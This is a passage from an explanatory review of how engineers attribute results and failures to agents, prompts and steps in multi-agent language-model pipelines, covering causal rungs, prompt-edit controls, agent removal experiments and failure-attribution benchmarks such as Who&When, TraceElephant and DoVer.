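The scores were more dependable as a guide to changing the prompt. In a separate test of 60 failures, Tan and colleagues hid the highest-scoring prompt tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked in all 60 cases and required hiding an average of 1.7 tokens. It didn't necessarily produce a correct answer, but it shows that the high-scoring tokens affected the mistake, including in cases where no one could say how.

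Mathematics was the hardest area, and the graphs left many of its failures unexplained. In one, the model had to continue a calculation of 1.0175 to the power of 20 and chose the digit 0 instead of 1. The researchers think explaining this would require following the calculation through individual neurons. In another, the graph traced most of the preference for the wrong token to the marker at the start of the text, and very little to the reasoning in the prompt. Removing sentences of that reasoning could have shown that they hardly mattered, but not what the model relied on instead.

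## What do the scores show about cause and effect?

Scores from reruns measure real effects, because someone changes part of the system and records what happens to the result. But an engineer may want to know something else, such as what went wrong in one particular run. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort causal questions by the evidence they require.

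### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl's scheme is a ladder with three rungs. Joshi and colleagues apply it mainly to the insides of networks, but it also fits pipelines:

| Rung | Question about the bridge pipeline | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do runs fail more often when the checker corrects the draft? | Traces of ordinary runs |
| Intervention | Does removing the checker change the success rate? | Runs with and without the checker |
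| Counterfactual | Would this failed run have succeeded without the checker? | The failed run, plus a model of what would have stayed the same |

Association concerns P(Y | X = x), the probability of a result Y among the cases where X happened to be x. Intervention concerns P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. A counterfactual concerns what Y would have been in a single case, where X and Y are already known, if X had been different. These form three levels, from lowest to highest, and evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one.

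A step can be associated with failure even when it improves the results. Suppose the checker in the bridge pipeline corrects 20% of the drafts. After a correction, 60% of the answers are right, compared with 85% when the checker leaves the draft alone, so corrections are associated with failure. But without the checker, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 70%. If the other drafts are unaffected, only 10% of the corrected drafts were right to begin with, and the checker raised that to 60%.

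Reading a trace gives the weakest evidence about cause and effect. An LLM judge may attribute a wrong answer to the retriever because a bad passage came before it, but nobody has changed the passage to see whether the answer changes. The Semantic Shapley Value also starts by reading one trace, although its developers tested a sample of the links by deleting text and rerunning an agent.

Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values from reruns and *ContextCite* weights all come from interventions. Joshi and colleagues list changes to a prompt among their examples of interventions, but they class SHAP as associational because it doesn't intervene on the process that generated the data. The two classifications make sense for different questions. Changing the income on a loan application shows how income affects a model's prediction, but not how income affects repayment. An engineer who scores a pipeline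 is asking about the system, so rerunning it with a changed prompt is the relevant intervention.

### Explaining a single failure

"The retriever caused this failure" is a counterfactual claim. It means that the same run would have succeeded if the retriever had acted differently. Joshi and colleagues describe Pearl's procedure for evaluating such a claim:

1. Use the observed run to infer the hidden factors that led to its result.
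2. Change the part in question.
3. Work out the new result with the hidden factors held fixed.

An ordinary rerun carries out only step 2. The hidden factors in a pipeline include the random draws that selected each token, and a rerun normally replaces them with new draws.

For example, suppose the writer answers "1923" half the time and "1932" half the time, whether or not its prompt includes the passage about the start of construction. Removing the passage then has an average effect of zero. But with the same random draws, removing it might change none of the answers, or it might change all of them, correcting every failed run and spoiling every successful one. Reruns with new draws can't distinguish these cases, because the success rate is 50% in both.

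Some recent methods reuse the original random draws after changing the prompt, so that chance doesn't affect the comparison. But the result then depends on how the software converts random numbers into tokens. For example, if the software lists the most likely tokens first, a small change in the prompt can reorder them, and the same random number may then select a different token. The choice of conversion rule can therefore change the counterfactual output even when the probabilities stay the same.

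An engineer can keep the trace up to a certain step, change that step, and rerun the rest many times. If correcting the retriever's query leads to the right answer in 70% of the reruns, that is a good reason to work on the retriever. But the 70% is an average over reruns and doesn't establish what would have happened with the original random draws. A rerun can establish that only if every later step is deterministic, as when ordinary code formats the final answer.

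Researchers often word claims more strongly than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. In 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores, the wording could imply a higher rung of the ladder than the method supported. This figure is rough because the classification counts words such as "encodes" as counterfactual claims, which researchers may not have meant. Not counting the most conventional phrases as overstatements lowers it to 47.0%. It is easy to make the same mistake with pipelines, for example by rewording "removing the checker lowers the success rate" as "the checker saved this answer".

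### Changing a prompt also changes its wording

Interventions are also imperfect tests, because they change a prompt's wording along with the fact being tested, and models can react to harmless changes in wording. For example, replacing "he" with "she" to test whether a patient's gender affects a diagnosis also gives the model a different text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with the way it is expressed.

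Causal inference usually assumes that every way of making a change has the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. If changing a pronoun affects the model differently from writing "patient gender: female", there is no single effect of gender to measure.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 919 medical questions in which gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. When they swapped all the gendered words, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. They then had another model paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap had. The answer changed 14.1% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate is poor evidence that the model was sensitive to gender in particular.

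A version with 70 billion parameters was more stable, with rates of 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases. The difference between the two rates was significant, so gender seemed to affect the larger model's output, but much less than a reader would conclude from the 7.4% alone.

The researchers used three controls in their later experiments:

- **Paraphrase.** A language model rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. The amount of rewording has to match the edit under test. On one question, answers changed 6% of the time when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%.
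- **Fixed sentence.** The researchers add an irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This is simpler, but it may change far fewer tokens than the edit.
- **Resampling.** They run the unchanged prompt repeatedly, which shows how much the output varies by chance alone.

They applied these controls to MedPerturb, a set of patient descriptions that earlier researchers had used to argue that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Their experiment used 100 descriptions and three yes/no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They edited the descriptions in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases or making the language more colourful. With two Llama models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests.

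After a correction for the number of tests, only 5 of the 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and neither gender edit had such an effect.

The results depended heavily on the choice of control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than resampling did, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with paraphrasing. Uncertain and colourful language also changed the output more than the fixed sentence did in several tests, but these edits changed many more tokens. An engineer who controls only for randomness could therefore mistake a general sensitivity to wording for the effect of a particular piece of information.

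Gender may still have had an effect in these tests. A set of 100 descriptions is too small to reveal subtle effects. Rewording a medical case can also accidentally change its meaning, which makes the effect of swapping gender harder to distinguish from the effect of paraphrasing. The method does detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time.

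It also detected a weaker effect in Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Qwen3-32B classified each of 4,472 people as a professor or a nurse. Yang and colleagues found that changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by 0.49 on average, a highly significant difference that multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. Swapping the gender changed the model's choice only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model already strongly favoured one profession in most cases. The choices alone might therefore suggest that the model was practically unbiased.

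A larger raw effect can be weaker evidence than a smaller, more consistent one. In DiscrimEval, a test of bias in decisions such as who should get a loan, changing a person's demographic details moved the log-odds by as much as 1.00, but in none of the 14 demographic comparisons did the effect differ significantly from that of paraphrasing. The effect in the biographies was half as large but consistent across thousands of cases.

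Leave-one-out scores for sentences have the same weakness. Deleting a passage from the writer's prompt removes the information in it, but also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. To check whether the information mattered, an engineer could reword the passage as well as delete it. If the answer changes when the passage is deleted but not when it is reworded, the information probably made the difference.

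### Four ways to change an agent

Agents raise a similar difficulty, since one can change an agent in several ways. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared four interventions:

- **Removal** takes the agent out of the pipeline.
- **Imagined removal** leaves the pipeline alone and asks an LLM judge to predict what would happen without the agent.
- **Model replacement** keeps the agent's role, prompt and tools but runs it on another model, in this case GPT-OSS-120B.
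- **Prompt optimisation** keeps the model and gives the agent an automatically improved prompt.

Their scores are positive when a change raises the success rate, which reverses the sign used for the bridge pipeline.

Lu and colleagues tested crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft), office tasks (WorkBench), research in a large collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each pipeline had four or five specialised agents running on GPT-5.4. In some pipelines, the agents worked independently. In others, they exchanged findings, reported to an orchestrator that assigned the work, or did both. The researchers scored the agents on 100 tasks per benchmark and tested repairs on 200 others, repeating each experiment three times.

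The four interventions gave different results for which agents mattered. In every pipeline with an orchestrator, removing it did more damage than removing any other agent, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34. Replacing the orchestrator's model had little effect, with values between −0.04 and +0.03. The pipelines needed an orchestrator, but GPT-OSS-120B could do the job about as well as GPT-5.4.

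The programming pipeline had a Coder, the only agent allowed to edit the solution. In the two arrangements without an orchestrator, removing the Coder had a Shapley value of −0.62 or −0.64, while improving its prompt scored only 0.02 to 0.03. An engineer who used the removal scores to decide what to improve could waste a lot of effort on this agent. Those scores mostly reflect the editing rule that the developers wrote into the pipeline, which anyone could find by reading the code.

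Replacement scores also depend on the substitute model. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes on PlanCraft, and the ranking of the less important agents changed depending on which one they used. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. Among three Qwen3 models, the 32-billion-parameter model was no better a substitute overall than the 8-billion-parameter one.

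### Imagined and real removals

Imagined removal is much cheaper than actual removal. On PlanCraft, predicting the results for every combination of agents cost about $7 per arrangement, compared with $264 for running them. But the judge was wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, usually by predicting success when the reduced pipeline failed.

Judges were better at ranking combinations of agents than at predicting their success rates. For pipelines with an orchestrator and no other communication between agents, GPT-5.4's predictions on PlanCraft had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the real results, but their R² was −39.48. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average, so these were far worse than giving the average. The judge often ranked worse combinations lower, but greatly overestimated how well they would do.

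More capable judges weren't reliably better, and GPT-5-mini often outperformed GPT-5.4. Lu and colleagues also tried giving the judge a detailed rubric, having it criticise its own predictions, and taking a majority vote of three predictions, but none of these helped consistently.

The judges did well where the answer was obvious. In the programming pipeline with independent agents, every combination without the Coder failed, and the judges mostly predicted this, with an R² between 0.79 and 0.96. They did worst on document research with independent agents, where even the full pipeline succeeded only 4% of the time. The judges predicted much higher success rates, and their rankings were nearly the reverse of the real ones.

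Real removals aren't perfectly repeatable either. When the researchers repeated them on PlanCraft with the models' sampling temperature set to zero, the rankings from separate runs still had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86. A judge can't be expected to agree with the real results much more closely than results from separate runs agree with each other. This also makes counterfactual questions about single runs harder to answer, because a rerun may differ from the original even with random sampling turned off.

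An imagined removal therefore only predicts what a real removal would do, and provides no evidence from an actual intervention. It could still help an engineer decide which real removals to try first.

### When agents duplicate one another

Lu and colleagues also checked whether leave-one-out scores rank agents in the same order as Shapley values. The rank correlation, averaged over the benchmarks and arrangements, was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the intervention. Computing leave-one-out scores took 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than computing Shapley values.

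Some of this agreement came from agents the pipeline couldn't work without. If every combination without the Coder fails, both methods will put the Coder at the same end of the ranking. When the researchers kept such agents in place and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average.

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values disagreed much more when agents were redundant. Two agents in the WorkBench pipeline had the same role, handling customer records and email. As with the three agents that gave the same answer, leave-one-out scores missed contributions that Shapley values captured. For removals, the correlation between the two methods fell to 0.50 when the agents worked independently and 0.10 when they exchanged findings.

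The disagreement had little effect on repairs. Lu and colleagues changed the agents one after another, in the order each method gave, and averaged the success rate over all the steps. The average was only 0.004 lower with leave-one-out scores than with Shapley values. A method can put agents that barely affect the result in the wrong order without doing much harm.

### Choosing which agent to repair

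These experiments also show how useful the scores are for improving a pipeline. On WorkBench, removing the agent that looked most worth removing raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. On document research, removing even one agent made results worse, and removing several agents usually hurt performance on every benchmark.

On WorkBench, replacing the models of the one to three highest-ranked agents raised success by 1.5 to 6.5 points, but also raised token use by 19% to 73%. On the programming tasks, the success rate was 68.25% with one agent replaced and 57.75% with four replaced.

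Better prompts usually helped most. Giving them to one to three agents raised success on WorkBench by 10.5 to 15 points. On PlanCraft, changing three prompts worked better than changing all of them, with a success rate of 44.2% compared with 41.5%, and used 25% fewer tokens.

An earlier method, CG-OPO, chooses which prompts to improve by calculating Shapley values from removals. Lu and colleagues suspected this was the wrong basis, since an agent can be essential yet gain nothing from a better prompt. They compared CG-OPO with scores that directly measure the effect of the new prompt. The table gives the success rate after changing one agent's prompt, averaged over the benchmarks and arrangements.

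| How the agent was chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from removals (CG-OPO) | 44.2% |
| Leave-one-out scores from new prompts | 48.0% |
| Shapley values from new prompts | 49.1% |

The biggest difference was on WorkBench, where changing one prompt raised success by 11 points with the new leave-one-out scores and by 4 points with CG-OPO. The leave-one-out scores took 79% fewer tokens to calculate than Shapley values from new prompts, and 12% fewer than CG-OPO.

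The method takes extra work, because someone must write improved prompts for all the agents before scoring them. Scoring the agents is then close to testing the repair itself. This is a sensible way to choose a repair, and the separate test tasks make the comparison fair. But a successful repair doesn't show why the new prompt worked. The optimiser often replaced short descriptions with examples, procedures and instructions to verify the work, and any of these could have been responsible.

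### Accuracy and ethics in a medical pipeline

An agent's importance also depends on the result one measures. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a medical pipeline in which one agent assigns cases to specialists, the specialists discuss them, and other agents review the reasoning and the safety of the advice. They replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 27B in one role at a time. They measured accuracy on 100 exam questions about diagnosis and treatment, and performance on 200 questions about medical ethics.

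The agents' ranking by accuracy was nearly the reverse of their ranking by ethics. Replacing the specialists' model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement for any role. The safety reviewer was an exception, since replacing its model lowered both accuracy (by 0.01) and the ethics score (by 0.08).

The researchers then replaced the models used by the specialists, by the agent that assigns cases, and by the agent that reviews the reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy stayed the same. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The attribution scores correctly identified roles that would benefit from another model, but that didn't mean the pipeline would work better without those roles.

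The evidence for the reversed ranking is weaker than the evidence for the repair. With only 100 questions, each answer changes accuracy by 0.01, so a few different answers could reorder the agents. The experiment does show why it is important to state what an "importance" score measures, because someone who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to change the specialists' model.

### Effects that depend on the other parts

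The parts of an agent's prompt can also affect one another. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers often add to an agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of instructions in the prompt. The reflection block, for example, told the model to assess its progress after each step.

The main test used 100 HotpotQA questions that require information from more than one document. The score was F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results for two Llama models.

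| Components | F1 with 8 billion parameters | F1 with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| All except reflection | 0.210 | 0.429 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.372 |

Adding reflection to tools lowered the smaller model's score by 0.072 and raised the larger model's score by the same amount. But in the larger model, adding it to the other four components lowered the score by 0.057. An engineer working with the larger model would therefore conclude that reflection was helpful if they tested it only with tools, but harmful if they tested it only in the full agent.

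The results also varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model got 22% right with tools alone and 43% with structured reasoning and reflection as well. With all the components, it got 24%. Reflection had a Shapley value of 0.065 on these problems and 0.004 on HotpotQA.

Some of this apparent interaction could be noise. Liu repeated 16 of the HotpotQA combinations with ten random seeds for the smaller model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.193, a smaller drop than in the table but still statistically significant. All five components together averaged 0.177. The results for the larger model come from one seed, and its best combination did not score significantly higher than all five components. The reversal with model size is therefore plausible but still needs repeating.

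Some of the more striking interactions look doubtful. Liu reports that adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to planning, tools and reflection together raised it by 0.094. That gain depends on a score of 0.254 for the four components combined, but the same combination averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds.

A formula that gave each component a fixed effect, with no interactions, explained 91.6% of the variation between the 32 combinations. It also predicted combinations left out of the fitting better than a formula with an extra term for every pair of components. Most of the variation came from whether the agent had tools, but the tools block also contained the instructions for submitting an answer. An agent without the block might fail because it lacked those instructions, even if it could have found the answer.

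Wording also affects the results. Liu rewrote the components in three styles and compared six combinations. Tools alone beat all five components together in every style, but the rankings of the six combinations correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49 between styles. A measured effect of reflection may therefore be partly due to how the prompt asks for it.

### From a score to a causal claim

A complete causal claim must specify the change, the state of the other parts, the measure and the tasks. For the checker in the bridge pipeline, the claim would be that removing the checker while leaving the retriever and writer unchanged lowers the share of right answers on this test set from 80% to 70%. If enough reruns support that claim, it describes a real effect, whether or not anyone understands the network. The causal claim for a Shapley value is longer because the value averages the effect of the same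 change over pipelines with different agents present.

The effect may not carry over to other tasks. Joshi and colleagues use the term "transportability" for the question of when a causal effect found in one setting will hold in another. On the original test set, the checker corrected 20% of the drafts and raised their success rate from 10% to 60%, which accounts for the 10 points it added overall. If users mostly ask easier questions, the checker might correct only 4% of the drafts. Even if it still raised their success rate by 50 points, it would add only 2 points overall. We could predict this drop if we knew which drafts the checker corrects and how often it succeeds, but not from the score of 0.1 alone.

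## Do attributions help find faults in pipelines?

Attribution can help an engineer find faults, but not reliably enough to replace inspection. Scores averaged over a test set can guide repairs, but they don't show what went wrong in a particular run. Failure attribution is meant to identify the agent and step that caused the run to fail. Most methods use an LLM judge to locate the mistake in the trace, without rerunning the pipeline to test the answer. On the best-known benchmark, the strongest recent methods identify the responsible agent in about two thirds of failed runs and the exact step in just under half.

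### Two definitions of the responsible step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 pipelines. The pipelines tried to answer questions that require web searches, files and other tools. The benchmark labels one agent and one step as the cause of each failure.

Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose τ is a failed run, and τ′ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow correctly from it. Step t is a decisive error if

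Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition in their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min { t : Z(s₁, …, sₜ, c) = 1 for every possible continuation c },

where s₁, …, sₜ are the steps so far. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent fails to catch it.

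Different agents can be at fault under the two definitions. Suppose the retriever in the bridge pipeline finds only the passage about the start of construction, the writer drafts "1923", and the checker approves it, even though the checker's model gives the right year when someone asks it directly. A better search would have led to the right answer, so the retriever made the decisive error under the Who&When definition. The checker is responsible under the TraceElephant definition, because it could still have corrected the draft.

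Both definitions are difficult to apply literally. The first assumes that everything after the correction goes well, so even a harmless slip could count as decisive if it was the first mistake in the run. The second requires every continuation to fail, but a language model samples tokens at random, so recovery is almost always possible. Annotators therefore have to judge which mistakes were serious and what each agent's role required.

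Both definitions are also counterfactual, but the annotators read and discussed the records without correcting the step and rerunning the pipeline. A high score on either benchmark therefore shows agreement with expert annotators, which is weaker evidence than a successful repair.

### Agreement between human annotators

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the Who&When failures. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

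For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured the experts' agreement before discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts agreed far more than chance would predict, but their disagreements limit how precisely anyone can measure a judge's accuracy.

Agreement was lower when annotators could mark as many steps as they liked. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 runs, with no guidance on which strategy was right. Of the steps that anyone marked as causing failure, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different views of how an agent should do its task. For example, one expert may think the agent should have searched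 the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made LLM judges look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. They instead ranked steps by how many experts marked them, and compared that ranking with one from three runs of a judge. On their measure, where a perfect ranking scores 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short, automatically designed pipelines, compared with 0.31 for random rankings. On a hand-designed pipeline with longer runs, it scored 0.44 and random rankings scored 0.13. The judge's rankings clearly match the experts' to some extent, but the second result is still far from agreement.

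Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and thought the label was uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the pipeline had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes. In one run, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem, so blaming either agent alone would leave out the other's mistake.

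These uncertain labels also affect comparisons between judges. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. The samples are tiny, but GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on the clear cases and worse on the uncertain ones, so ranking them by overall accuracy could easily put them in the wrong order.

### From Who&When to TraceElephant

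Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge. It either read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the record contained the mistake.

Reading everything at once was the best method for naming the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, while reading one step at a time was best for naming the step, at 14.2%. These two figures are often quoted together, but they come from different methods. Random guesses would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step, so even the best method for finding the step was barely better than chance.

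The judges were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In Magentic-One, the hand-designed pipeline, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. An engineer could use this result to decide which agent to examine first, even though many of the individual attributions were wrong.

Accuracy was low partly because the Who&When records contain what each agent wrote, but not the full input it received. If an engineer sees only that the writer drafted "1923", they can't tell whether the writer ignored the passage with the right date or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from these records.

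TraceElephant, released in April 2026, provides complete traces of 220 failures from three systems, along with the agents' prompts, tools and code. One of the systems, SWE-Agent, is a single agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate parts. Chen and colleagues again used GPT-4o as their main judge, which makes it easier to separate the effect of better records from the effect of a better model.

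Of the methods that only read the traces, the best let the judge open individual steps as needed. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the information about the system, accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Recording every prompt may therefore be one of the simplest ways to make a pipeline's faults easier to find.

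Chen and colleagues also let the judge test up to three suspected steps by changing their inputs and rerunning the pipeline. This raised accuracy only slightly, to 66.7% for identifying the faulty agent and 33.3% for the faulty step. The test covered only whether the agent's behaviour improved over the next three steps, so it didn't show that the whole task would have succeeded.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Judges found the faulty step in 52% of cases when it was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. Early mistakes often look reasonable when they happen, and their effects may appear only many steps later.

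### MASPrism and CoLFA

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MASPrism*, tried to trace visible problems back to earlier mistakes without asking a judge for a written answer. Their method, released in May 2026, has a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the trace, and uses numbers that the model computes along the way:

1. Shorten every step so that the whole trace fits in the model's input.
2. Measure how surprising each step is, by averaging −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Treat the most surprising steps as symptoms, with priority for those that contain words such as "error".
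3. Find the earlier steps that receive the most attention from the symptoms.
4. Restore the full text of the symptoms and the suspected causes, have the model read the trace again, and rank the earlier steps.

In the last step, the score of an earlier step k for a symptom m is

s = (Aₘₖ / Āₘ) × (1 + max(0, Nₘ − Nₖ)),

where Aₘₖ is the attention that m gives to k, Āₘ is its average attention to earlier steps, and N is the average surprise. A step scores highly if a symptom attends to it strongly and is much more surprising than it. The method adds up the scores over all the symptoms and gives a bonus to steps that several symptoms point to.

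MASPrism found the step labelled as the error in 27.6% of the longer Who&When runs and 36.5% of the shorter ones, without being given the tasks' correct answers. A2P, a method that prompts the much larger GLM-5.1 to imagine corrections and predict their results, scored 20.7% and 43.7%. Across all 184 failed runs, MASPrism found the step in about 34% and A2P in about 36%. MASPrism's main advantages are its accuracy on longer runs and its speed. It processes a longer run in less than three seconds.

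On TRAIL, a benchmark that marks several errors in each trace, MASPrism recovered 59% of the error locations in one set of tasks, compared with 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, MASPrism could submit up to ten locations per trace, and the traces averaged 31 locations, so random choices would have recovered roughly a third of the errors. These scores also can't be compared with those on Who&When, which allows only one guess.

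*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) instead reorganises the trace before a judge reads it. It starts from the final result and works back through the steps where one agent passed work to another or where distinctive text, such as an unusual number, reappeared. It gives the judge these steps in detail, replaces repeated text with references, and briefly summarises everything else. In the bridge pipeline, this would connect "1923" in the final answer to the draft and to the passage it came from.

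With GLM-5.3-Flash as the judge, CoLFA found the right agent in 66.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 46.7%. It found the right agent in 64.7% and the right step in 44.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 69.6% and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It used about 7,000 tokens per trace with the GLM and DeepSeek models, fewer than any of the ten other methods that Luo and colleagues reran.

CoLFA was only slightly more accurate than the next-best method, CORRECT, which gives the judge examples of past errors. With the same GLM model, CORRECT found the right step in 82 of 184 failures (44.6%), four fewer than CoLFA, but used almost three times as many tokens.

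Faults are still hard to find in longer traces. The traces in LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failures, average 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact faulty step in 21.8% of them with DeepSeek and 23.6% with GLM. With GLM, it came within five steps in 36.2% of traces, which would still save an engineer a lot of reading.

### Comparing the scores

The main results use different traces, labels and information:

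| Study | Benchmark | Did the judge see the task's right answer? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | Who&When | Average of with and without | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, reading only | TraceElephant | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | TraceElephant | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Who&When | No | Not reported | 34% |
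| Luo and colleagues, GLM | Who&When | Yes | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM | LongRCA | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rise from 14.2% to 46.7% therefore exaggerates the progress. When given the right answers, the original step-by-step method found about 20% of the Who&When steps using GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues reran that method with newer models, and it found 29% to 30%. The improvement comes partly from better models and partly from better methods.

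Recent models also do fairly well without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra, when prompted directly, named the right step in 52.4% of shorter Who&When runs and 35.7% of longer ones, while Claude Opus 5 scored 50.8% and 35.7%. The percentages correspond to test sets of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, which would make Terra right about 47% of the time overall. This is close to CoLFA's result, although CoLFA used cheaper models and the full set of failures.

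### Testing a suspected fault

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA identifies would repair the runs. DoVer, whose name is short for "do-then-verify", tests this directly. It divides a failed run into trials, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out. For each trial, it does the following:

1. An LLM judge suggests which agent and step caused the failure, and why.
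2. A language model turns the suggestion into a change, such as a clearer instruction to an agent or a revised plan.
3. The software restores the pipeline to its state just before that step, makes the change, and reruns everything that follows.
4. It repeats the rerun three times and records whether the task succeeds.

In the bridge pipeline, for example, DoVer could change the retriever's instruction from "find when the bridge was built" to "find when the bridge opened to traffic", then check whether the final answer changes from 1923 to 1932.

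Ma and colleagues called a suspected fault validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded. They called it refuted if most of the reruns followed the change but made little progress, and partly validated if they made more progress but fewer than two succeeded. They called everything else inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't followed the new instruction.

| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
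|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (general tasks, all levels) | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA (easiest level) | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The refuted cases show why testing a judge's suggestion is useful. In one, the judge blamed a browsing agent for failing to find a file about train passengers, but the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file again didn't help. Someone who relied on the judge's explanation might have wasted time improving the agent's search.

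Some of the inconclusive cases were also useful. The browsing agent in Magentic-One couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files properly, so better instructions had no effect. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could repair three cases it previously couldn't.

The repair rate is the share of reruns that succeeded after a change, so it includes any that would have succeeded without the change. If unchanged reruns of a task succeed 30% of the time, the probability that at least two out of three succeed is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%, so a useless change would often count as validating the suspected fault. A comparison with unchanged reruns from the same step would show how much the change had helped.

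A successful change to a step also doesn't prove that the step was at fault. If an engineer tells the checker to look up every date itself, the bridge run may succeed even though the retriever made the mistake. Ma and colleagues found that several changes could each repair the same failure. Any of them would do for an engineer who only needs the pipeline to work, but there can still be several possible explanations for the failure after a repair.

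The DoVer paper also compares DoVer with two methods that have a model criticise the final answer and then try again. Neither method repaired any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. Going back to the suspected step seems to matter when the end of a run contains too little information to recover from an early mistake.

### Feature scores and behaviour ratings

Chaduvula and colleagues argue that conventional attribution scores can't reliably locate faults in an agent's run. They support this by comparing a simple classification task with two benchmarks for agents, but they didn't score agents by removing them or rerunning a pipeline.

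The classification task was to decide whether a job posting was for an IT job. The researchers scored the importance of each word in a posting, changed the posting slightly, and checked whether the words stayed in a similar order. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. These correlations measure how stable the scores are, not whether they correctly describe what the classifier did, since a method that always ranked the words alphabetically would also be very stable.

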